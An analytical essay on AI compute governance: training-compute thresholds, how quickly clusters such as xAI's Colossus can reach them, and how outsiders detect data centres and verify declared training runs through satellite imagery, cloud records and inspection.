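These times assume that the developer uses every chip for one run, which is unusual at the largest sites. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would cut them by up to half, because chips perform 8-bit operations faster and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Higher utilisation would make less difference. At the 50% assumed in the Commission's worked examples, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in 23 days instead of 29.

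The EU's two-week deadline allows far more computation at one end of this table than at the other. When Colossus had 25,000 chips, a run would have taken almost the whole two weeks to reach 10²⁵. In the same time, a cluster with 1.1 million H100-equivalents could do slightly more computation than Epoch AI estimates for all of Grok 4's training. The law does require notice "without delay", so a developer that planned such a run and delayed the notice would be taking a legal risk. But a company could start the run within hours of its estimate and report it at the two-week deadline, after it had finished.

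The 10²⁶ threshold has the same problem in a milder form. The largest cluster could reach it in about a month in 2024 and can now reach it in less than three days. A rule that takes effect only at the threshold gives almost no warning, so any useful warning has to come from the developer's plans or from the cluster itself.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds argue that a count of operations is a poor measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend it in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter to identify models worth examining. They think other evidence, such as tests of the model's abilities, should decide which safety measures the developer has to take. They also point out that a developer can estimate compute before training a model, while test results exist only once there is something to test. This is the measure's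 main attraction for an overseer worried about how quickly clusters can be built.

Sara Hooker (2024), then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to base rules on. Her examples include small models that outperform much larger ones, such as the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion adjustable weights, which beat the older Falcon model with 180 billion. Comparing weights somewhat overstates the difference in compute, because small models often train on more data. The Commission's guidelines estimate a standard language model's training operations by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model trains on) and then by six. The developers report about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 3.5 trillion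 for Falcon, so the smaller model used about 7 × 10²³ operations and the larger about 4 × 10²⁴. A fivefold saving within months is still large, so Hooker's objection holds in a weaker form.

Better algorithms make this worse over time. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At the central rate, the abilities that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would take 10²⁵ about 27 months later. Regulators would have to keep lowering a threshold to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, but keep raising it to catch only the leading models, because the leading runs keep growing. The rules don't always make clear which aim they serve. The EU's law leans towards catching only the leading models, since it defines the abilities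 it is concerned with by comparison with the most advanced models.

Developers also now use much more compute after the first long training run, for instance on reinforcement learning. California and the EU both add this to the total. The EU also counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a "parent" model and can gain much of its ability, but the EU leaves the compute used to train the parent out of the smaller model's total. None of the thresholds includes the compute a finished model uses when it works longer on a question, even though this can noticeably improve its answers.

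The EU rules partly address missed models by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, but the Commission would first have to learn that the model exists. I think the evidence favours Heim and Koessler on the narrow question of who should have to report early. Hooker's examples mostly show that a threshold will miss some capable small models, and they don't include another signal that an overseer could use before training. A FLOP count would be a bad test of which models are safe enough to release, but neither side proposes using it that way.

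Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They would regulate the largest developers as companies, identified by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. A company's security, internal use of unreleased models and general conduct can all create risks that no single model's FLOP count measures. The state laws already partly do this by combining a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

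Regulating the developer would help oversight keep up with fast construction, because the duties would already apply when the company decided to build its next cluster. Whether a rule covered newcomers, though, would depend heavily on what it measured. At roughly $25,000 or more per H100, the chips for the original Colossus would have cost at least $2.5 billion. A rule based on spending, with hardware included, could have covered xAI in 2024, while one based on the previous year's revenue might well have missed it.

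### How many models will cross each line

A threshold is useful as a filter only if it picks out few enough models for an authority to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10²⁵ line and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Both are 90% ranges, and they depend on investment and the growth of training runs continuing roughly as Kumar and Manning assume.

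They also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028. This keeps the workload manageable, but over time the threshold would stop covering models as capable as those it once covered. It would also make planning harder for developers, since a competitor's larger run could change their obligations.

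A cluster threshold would also leave an authority with a fairly short list. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and on the 8-bit reading a cluster needs 50,500 of them to reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is enough chips for at most about 300 such clusters. The real number must have been much lower, because the largest sites each hold many times 50,500 and many chips sit in smaller sites.

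## Could an outsider have seen the cluster coming?

An outsider with frequent satellite images of the right factory in Memphis could have seen work start in late April 2024, just over four months before 100,000 chips were running. But few people outside the project had a reason to look at that factory before xAI announced its plans in June. The images would also have shown little to distinguish the future Colossus from any other old building under renovation.

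No current rule requires companies to report new clusters, so an authority has to find them itself or read about them in the news. Some of the best public evidence on how well outsiders can do this comes from Epoch AI's database of 96 AI data centres.

### From a fan count to a chip count

Epoch AI usually begins with a lead, such as a news report, a company announcement or an entry in someone else's database. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county and spotted a large patch of newly cleared land. They compared the buildings on it with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites while searching for others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio, they came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

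Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Local permits provide some of the details missing from the images. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the owner's name, the number of planned buildings, and the size of the generators. Total generator capacity often matches a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity.

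Direct information about power is often scarce, as Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch therefore estimates power mainly from cooling, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat that has to be removed.

The analysts first identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans, ideally in images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. A statistical model, which Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the amount of heat each unit can remove. The next step converts cooling into IT power:

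IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because power supplies and lighting give off heat too. The last step converts IT power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

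Epoch's worked example is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute for the same equipment. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons per minute, so the permit implies a capacity of 211.7 megawatts, which differs from the model's estimate by less than 1%.

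The example stops at cooling, but it is easy to extend to a chip count. Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and the power of the whole facility, which Epoch normally assumes is 1.2 times IT power for Google. The building would then have between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power. By Epoch's figures, the original Colossus used about 1,390 watts of IT power per H100. At that rate, the Omaha building could run roughly 126,000 to 151,000 H100s. Google mostly uses chips of its own design, so the actual number of chips could be quite different.

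Omaha is also an unusually good result. Epoch has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit those figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The specifications suggest that true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

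Epoch's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so an estimate of 139 megawatts implies a range of 99 to 195, and one estimate in five would be further off. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch's analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected because the building was far too small to use that much power. Comparing several independent sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building and settled on 147.

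### What the images showed at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what imagery adds to companies' own statements at Colossus and at a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation, a US non-profit, also analyses satellite images of nuclear facilities. The author had worked on Epoch's database, so the study isn't an independent check of Epoch's method.

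Khazna, the largest data-centre construction firm in the Middle East and North Africa, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. A free European satellite image from the previous day supports this, since it shows the outline of the plot and a dark line that turned out to be a road. An image from 3 May, more than five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards, but nothing about them pointed to a data centre.

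Khazna's next claim did not match the images. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The 18-day gap can't explain the difference, because images from late May and June still show foundation work. The steelwork was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

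The schedule also slipped. Khazna first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it had pushed the initial phase back to December 2026, and builders were still working on the roof that November.

Other projects show the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites a Financial Times report that used SynMax satellite data to predict that projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies denied any delay. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that images of Colossus 2 showed about 350 megawatts of cooling, although xAI's side had claimed a gigawatt.

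In all these cases, construction was later than announced. An overseer who believed the announcements would have prepared too early, which wastes effort but doesn't cause them to miss a cluster. Images are very useful for correcting this error. At Memphis in 2024, an overseer who relied on announcements would have prepared too late.

### What was visible at Memphis, and when

In an image of Colossus taken on 19 October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations, gas turbines with round exhaust stacks, backup generators and two kinds of cooling equipment. The newest substation was about the same size as one that the local utility had put at 150 megawatts, so the Federation inferred a similar capacity. This matched the utility's plan for the new substation, which was also for 150 megawatts.

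The study also found a mismatch in the number of turbines at Colossus. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35, but the Federation says xAI had permission for up to 15. The October satellite image showed 12.

This shows that an analyst can recognise the equipment at a famous site more than a year after it opened, but not that anyone could have found the site during construction. The dated record in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and a July 2024 map that the Federation reproduces are more useful for judging whether an outsider could have done so.

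| Date | What an outsider could have seen | Time relative to 100,000 chips running |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | New road beside the former Electrolux factory | 131 days before |
| June 2024 | Public announcement | 64 to 93 days before |
| 9 July 2024 | Utility's map of the site's substations | 55 days before |
| 22 July 2024 | Musk's post that training had started | 42 days before |
| 6 March 2025 | Second substation almost connected | 185 days after |

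The road appeared about nine days before the start date implied by xAI's 122-day count. It is the only physical change that Epoch AI describes before the cluster was running. Epoch's entries for August and September 2024 give chip numbers but don't describe equipment, and by June 2026 it had only five high-resolution images of the site. Epoch published its record of the site long after the events it covers. In April 2024, a new road at a disused factory would not have shown an observer that a cluster was coming.

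The utility's map was much more informative. On a 2023 satellite image, Memphis Light, Gas and Water had marked an existing 8-megawatt substation and a future 150-megawatt one. With Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead, 150 megawatts would power about 77,000 H100s, and the leading data centres of mid-2024 had the equivalent of about 100,000. Anyone who did this calculation could have concluded, 13 days before the first chips started training, that xAI was planning one of the largest clusters in the world.

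### Why a retrofit gives so little notice

The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages that an analyst can follow on a normal building site: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. A developer that takes over a finished factory starts with the installation of cooling and substations.

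On a new site, the finished roof is a useful milestone because months of visible construction come before it, and Epoch AI usually allows 150 days from then until the first chips run. At Memphis the roof was already years old when xAI arrived, so its completion date couldn't be used to predict when chips would run. An overseer who counted 150 days from the new road instead would have expected the first chips on 21 September. But the first chips started training after 89 days, and all 100,000 had been online for almost three weeks by 21 September.

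Colossus 2 was also a retrofit, but it was easier to follow because it needed much more equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing, next to the existing warehouse, to 28 February 2025. The site began operating 233 days later. Fifty-eight days before it did, SemiAnalysis had counted enough chillers there to cool roughly 200 megawatts. A later investor filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gave a similar figure of about 210 megawatts for the servers in the first phase.

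Counting chillers gave about eight weeks' notice of a large cluster in an existing building, and a good estimate of the cluster's size. It might have worked at the first Colossus too if someone had bought images in June and July 2024. But by 2025 analysts already knew which company and city to watch.

### The case against relying on images

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. Images don't readily show how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much electricity they draw. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that a camera can't see through a roof, but replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of a site's capacity.

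Epoch AI's work since then has weakened the objection for power capacity, but actual use is still hard to determine from images. In September 2025 Epoch cut its estimate of IT power at Colossus from 340 to 268 megawatts because xAI had removed some of the chillers. It restored the estimate in November, when it expected a new substation to be supplying the building. The images can't show whether xAI turned off a fifth of its chips in between or had cooling to spare.

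Images also can't show who is using a site. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus, and Epoch assumes the rental had started by 1 June. An image from 15 June shows no major change since February.

Heim and Pilz's point about chip type matters most for measuring compute. Colossus 2 needs about 850 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch's figures. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, needs about 2,100 because its chips do less computation per watt. An analyst who measured Horinger's 170 megawatts perfectly but assumed it used Colossus 2's chips would estimate 200,000 H100-equivalents. That is about two and a half times too many, a far larger error than the usual uncertainty about power.

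Site estimates also don't always describe a single cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, whether or not a network connects them. An authority enforcing a limit on clusters would need another way to find out whether the buildings are networked.

### Horinger

Horinger is a useful test because outside analysts can't use American permit records or Elon Musk's posts to track it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the project from satellite images, with help from company and local government announcements. Land clearing began on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony. Two of the site's three zones later got the dense cooling that AI chips need.

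The first AI building was operating by 11 June 2025, 20 months after the clearing began. Epoch inferred this partly from coloured smears over the cooling fans in satellite imagery. A satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments, so these smears appear only when a fan is spinning. Later images showed other signs of operation, such as water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside.

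By August 2026, three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. In a comparison published on 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the study, explains how Epoch checked its power estimate. The cooling equipment on four buildings, one of which wasn't yet running, could support 286 megawatts. The substation could supply 304 and the backup generators 230. These figures are reasonably close for three different kinds of equipment. Epoch also used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site had about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

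Part of this estimate comes from a reported figure rather than images. Epoch AI scales the buildings' capacity down from 286 megawatts to about 216, using the reported share of racks in use in the wider Horinger area, about 76%. If that share were wrong for Huawei's buildings, the estimate would be wrong too, and overhead images would not reveal the error.

The evidence can be even thinner at other Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at a larger data centre, also in Inner Mongolia, but identifies ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, only as a possible owner of the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, but claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

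Horinger shows that outsiders can measure a large foreign site that takes years to build and whose existence is not secret. The test would have been harder if Huawei had moved into an old factory.

### How much of the world's compute can outsiders see?

As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide because the worldwide total is estimated from chip sales.

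The missing 55% isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, leaves out most that opened before 2024, and includes planned sites only once construction has started. Its coverage has also risen quickly as it has put in more work. Coverage was about 15% in November 2025, with 13 American sites. It was 26% at the end of March 2026, according to Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center*, and 44% by September, with 86 sites. Existing data centres didn't become three times as visible in ten months, so the 45% mostly reflects how much of the cataloguing Epoch has done.

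The timing of images is a more serious limit for fast projects. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images, but each pixel covers 10 metres on a side. That is enough to show land clearing or a new roof, but too coarse to show one of Omaha's 5.5-metre fans. High-resolution images come less often. At Horinger, Epoch AI saw that one building was not yet fully operational on 5 March 2026 but was operating on 12 May. The 68 days between those dates are more than half the time xAI says it took to build Colossus.

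A government could close much of that gap by paying for images. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, weekly images of all 96 sites in Epoch's database would cost about $15 million a year, which most researchers couldn't afford but a large state easily could. Clouds would still block some of the images. The Federation suggests studying radar and thermal images, such as those from HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026 that can resolve heat sources down to 3.5 metres.

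The Federation considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too generic. If a developer built another cluster like Colossus in a disused factory, outsiders would probably learn of it first from a supplier, a utility or a news report, and only then order an image of the site.

### Finding smaller sites

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how well detection would work if an international agreement had to cover smaller and smaller amounts of compute. They say enforcement requires keeping new chips inside a monitored system, preventing misuse of the chips already there, and finding any capacity outside it. They argue that finding outside capacity would become unworkable first as the amounts shrink. The other two tasks concern chips that an authority already knows about or can track from the factory.

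The table lists their four size bands for sites that nobody is trying to hide. The last column uses the same assumptions as the earlier Colossus estimates, with H100s at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Can outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 2.9 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, because its cooling is unusual for a building of its size | 29 days |
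| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder, because hospitals and hotels use similar cooling | About 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign from outside | About 8 years |

The 10,000 threshold comes mainly from a test of Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The test also didn't measure how many warehouses the program would mistake for data centres in a search of a whole country, so it doesn't contradict the Federation's doubts about searching from scratch.

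The number of places to check rises steeply below that line. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Pilz and Heim's estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records are of limited help because factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with full confidence, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect sites at the top of that range to be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that they haven't fully investigated concealment and that how well it could work is very uncertain.

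Colossus was ten times the size at which detection is thought to start failing. The US cluster threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 50,500 H100s on the 8-bit reading, is also well above that size. But a cluster of 1,000 chips, which might escape detection, could reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for models in under a year.

Better algorithms will make smaller clusters matter more. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a task that needed all 100,000 of Colossus's chips in September 2024 would need about 10,000 by the end of 2026. That is the smallest size of cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can mostly find. The halving time is uncertain, and at 14 months, the slow end of its range, the drop to 10,000 chips would take until the middle of 2028.

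## Can anyone outside tell what is being trained there?

Colossus has probably been running Anthropic's Claude models for customers since about June 2026. The change didn't show in satellite images, and outsiders know about it only because the companies announced the arrangement.

The same AI chips can train a model, answer users' questions or run small experiments, and a company can switch them between these jobs in software. A site's capacity therefore sets only an upper limit on how much training happens there. For example, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion, or 27%, and the article estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads"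 and doesn't explain how it divides that compute among them. These shares also cover the whole company, so they reveal little about any one building.

Even training and serving overlap. Developers use finished models to write training data for new ones, and reinforcement learning also requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers. Chips doing this work run a model much as they would for a customer, and neither a camera nor a power meter can show whether the answers go to customers or into training.

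### How Colossus changed hands

In 2024 xAI owned and operated Colossus and trained its own models there. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026. On 6 May Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of the site's capacity, and that the chips would directly improve capacity for paying subscribers. Its co-founder Tom Brown wrote that the company was about to start "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus", according to Techopedia. Neither statement rules out training there later. Serving customers from Colossus can also free Anthropic's chips elsewhere for training.

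The two companies disclosed the terms in stages:

| Disclosed | By | Capacity | Price | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic | All of Colossus: over 300 megawatts, over 220,000 chips | Not given | Not given |
| 20 May 2026 | SpaceX, in its prospectus | Capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX, in its final prospectus | About 325,000 chips across both sites | Unchanged | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
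| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic, in its prospectus | All contracted capacity due by December | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

The May terms come from a passage of the SpaceX prospectus that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The June and October terms come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. The chip count for Colossus matches Epoch AI's breakdown of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s, which totals 230,000.

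Press reports differed on the length of the deal. Three years at the May price would cost about $45 billion, but Musk called the deal a 180-day lease, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). Both descriptions fit the June terms, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. In mid-November, Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found no report that either side had given notice.

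The lease matters for warning time because renting is much faster than building. Anthropic expected to have the whole site within a month of its announcement, and Epoch assumes it started on 1 June, 26 days later. If Anthropic had put every chip on one training run at 40% utilisation, it would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 days. An overseer watching for construction would have seen no sign of this, because the cluster was already there. The 26 days exclude the negotiations, but those were private.

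Colossus 2 is even harder to interpret. SpaceX told investors in May that it was training Grok 5 there and renting some of the site's capacity to Anthropic. The June figures suggest that the rented part was roughly 100,000 chips. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reports that Google also has a deal for xAI capacity. Even an exact estimate of Colossus 2's power would not show how much of it went into Grok 5.

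### Which company would have to report?

When xAI did everything at Colossus, any reporting duty would have fallen on xAI. After the lease, which company would have to report depends on what triggers the duty.

| Trigger | Who reports at Colossus | What the authority learns |
|---|---|---|
| Having a large cluster, as in the revoked US order | SpaceX, and possibly Anthropic | Location and total computing power |
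| Developing a large model, as in the EU and state laws | Anthropic for Claude, SpaceX for Grok | Facts about the model, though not necessarily where it was trained |
| Renting out compute, as some researchers propose | SpaceX | The customer and the amount of compute it used |
| Selling shares to the public | Both companies | Whatever matters to investors |

It is legally unclear whether a tenant with every chip in the building "possessed" the cluster under the US order, and no court is likely to settle the question now that the order has been revoked. If the tenant did not possess it, Anthropic could have started a very large run at Colossus without triggering the cluster duty. SpaceX's report would have been accurate but contained no sign of the run.

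Most of what outsiders know about the lease comes from securities law, which happened to apply because both companies were preparing to sell shares. Securities law is a poor substitute for a reporting rule. SpaceX argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission that it didn't have to file the contracts, partly because either side could end them with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors note that none of SpaceX's filings after the June prospectus had named Anthropic by the end of October. SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue to "Customer B", and outsiders learned that this was Anthropic only from a Bloomberg report citing an unnamed source.

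### What a cloud provider can see

A company that rents out chips knows more about their use than anyone except the customer. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what cloud providers already record. This includes which hardware a customer reserved and for how long, how much data moved between machines and in or out of the data centre, and how much energy the job used. Some providers also record how busy each chip was. For billing and security, they hold names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. For privacy reasons, they don't collect the customer's code or data.

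In a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Seferis and Fist ask whether these records could expose "compute structuring". The term comes from finance, where people split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a report to the authorities. A developer could similarly divide a training run into consecutive jobs, each below the threshold, or spread it over several accounts or providers that work in parallel. It could also try to make training look like another kind of computing. These tactics would make a violation harder to notice, but they wouldn't change the developer's legal duties under a rule that counts a model's total compute.

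Their approach is to classify each job from its technical traces and then look for jobs that belong together, including across providers. They don't expect to stop a determined developer completely, but they would count it as success if avoiding detection stretched a run to three years or more, because the rest of the field would have moved on. A typical frontier run takes about 100 days, and they assume nobody would accept a run longer than about 18 months. They conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical.

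I find this convincing for customers of the big clouds, but only if providers share information about big jobs with each other or with a central body, which Seferis and Fist say happens only partially today. Without that, each provider sees only its own part. A large developer may also split its work across clouds for ordinary business reasons, with nothing to hide. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and has built software that assigns its work to different chips across its suppliers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

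Sharing would also be commercially awkward. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could learn about its business from its use of their machines.

Cloud providers may also become a less complete source of information. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is starting to lease chips itself and place them in buildings that partners run. Those partners would know how much power each building uses, but they might not have the records of each job that a cloud provider keeps. This would bring Anthropic closer to xAI's position in 2024, when there was no separate provider to ask.

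### Checking what a developer declares

Where no provider can help, an authority has to start from the developer's own report and test it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, says a verifier has to check that declared uses of compute are reported truthfully and follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Satellite images help mainly with hidden sites, and the paper treats them as a supplement to stronger methods.

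A verifier can test a declared training run by repeating part of it. Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training. The verifier can pick an interval at random, load the weights saved at its start, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the weights saved at its end. The two won't always match exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the test must allow for some difference.

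Checking a small sample can be enough. If a developer had faked a tenth of the intervals, a verifier who checked 50 at random would miss all the fakes only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The computing needed depends on how often the developer saves the weights. For a run the size of Grok 4's with 100,000 saved intervals, repeating 50 of them would take 1,000 H100s about a week. With only 1,000 intervals, it would take about two years. But saving a large model 100,000 times would also be a considerable burden, so a real scheme would have to compromise between saving often and repeating long intervals.

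Repeating a declared run doesn't show whether the chips did anything else. To find out, the verifier has to estimate all the computing done at the site, perhaps from power meters, and check that the declared jobs add up to that total. This requires more precise power readings than distinguishing training from inference. At Colossus, a 10% error would leave 27,600 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about 11 days.

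### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with others into six layers. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself once fully developed, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The proposal covers thousands of AI chips in use for several months and is designed to work even if a state tries to cheat.

| Layer | What it checks | What it needs on site | How ready it is |
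|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of what each chip did, analysed confidentially | Chips with secure features, possibly replacing existing ones | Some features are common for cybersecurity; using them for verification poses unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared job | Devices that both sides have vetted, and a small trusted cluster for analysis | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
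| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared jobs can be reproduced and add up to the total | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and usually a separate trusted cluster | Could be added to existing chips; technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Staff who know about it and can report safely | Close to ready; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Any kind of violation, for example through inconsistent accounts | Access to the people who work there | Simple and has precedents; effectiveness unclear |
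| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | No cooperation from the site | In use in other fields; hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the chip and device layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are available sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

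Some of the six layers may also fail together. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens whistleblowing and interviews, and perhaps human intelligence as well. Network taps and analogue sensors would probably share trusted clusters, so a flaw in those clusters could affect both. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely" independent, which seems fair across the three groups (chips, devices and people) but less so within each one.

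Ordinary inspection would support several of these layers. Visitors could count chips, check the seals on sensors, trace the cables leaving the building and talk to staff, but they couldn't learn much about a training run by looking at the racks. The devices would have to be in place before the run, and at Colossus xAI started training 19 days after the first rack arrived. An authority that began designing its equipment when construction started would have been far too late, but one that already had tested devices in storage might have installed them in time if xAI had given it access.

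Baker and colleagues suggest limiting monitoring to large-scale computing to reduce its usual risks, such as leaked trade secrets and concentrated power. They also point out that a verified FLOP count only shows that a developer followed the rule, so showing that the rule reduces the danger takes separate evidence.

### Training across several sites

Splitting one training run across several sites makes both counting and checking harder. The main technical obstacle to splitting a run is the amount of data the sites have to exchange after every training step. For a model with a trillion weights stored in two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes. Sending that over a 300-gigabit-per-second link takes about 53 seconds, which is a long delay if each step takes only a few seconds.

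Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before it shares its results. Seferis and Fist cite experiments in which this reduced communication about 500-fold with similar performance. In the trillion-weight example, the average delay would fall to about a tenth of a second per step. However, those experiments used models with at most a billion weights and at most four servers with eight H100s each. Nobody knew at the time whether the methods would work as well at the frontier.

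Frontier developers instead connect a few very large sites with fast links. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres. Later that year, Microsoft said it was linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training jobs. These are the companies' own statements, and they don't show how much efficiency was lost or how common the practice has become.

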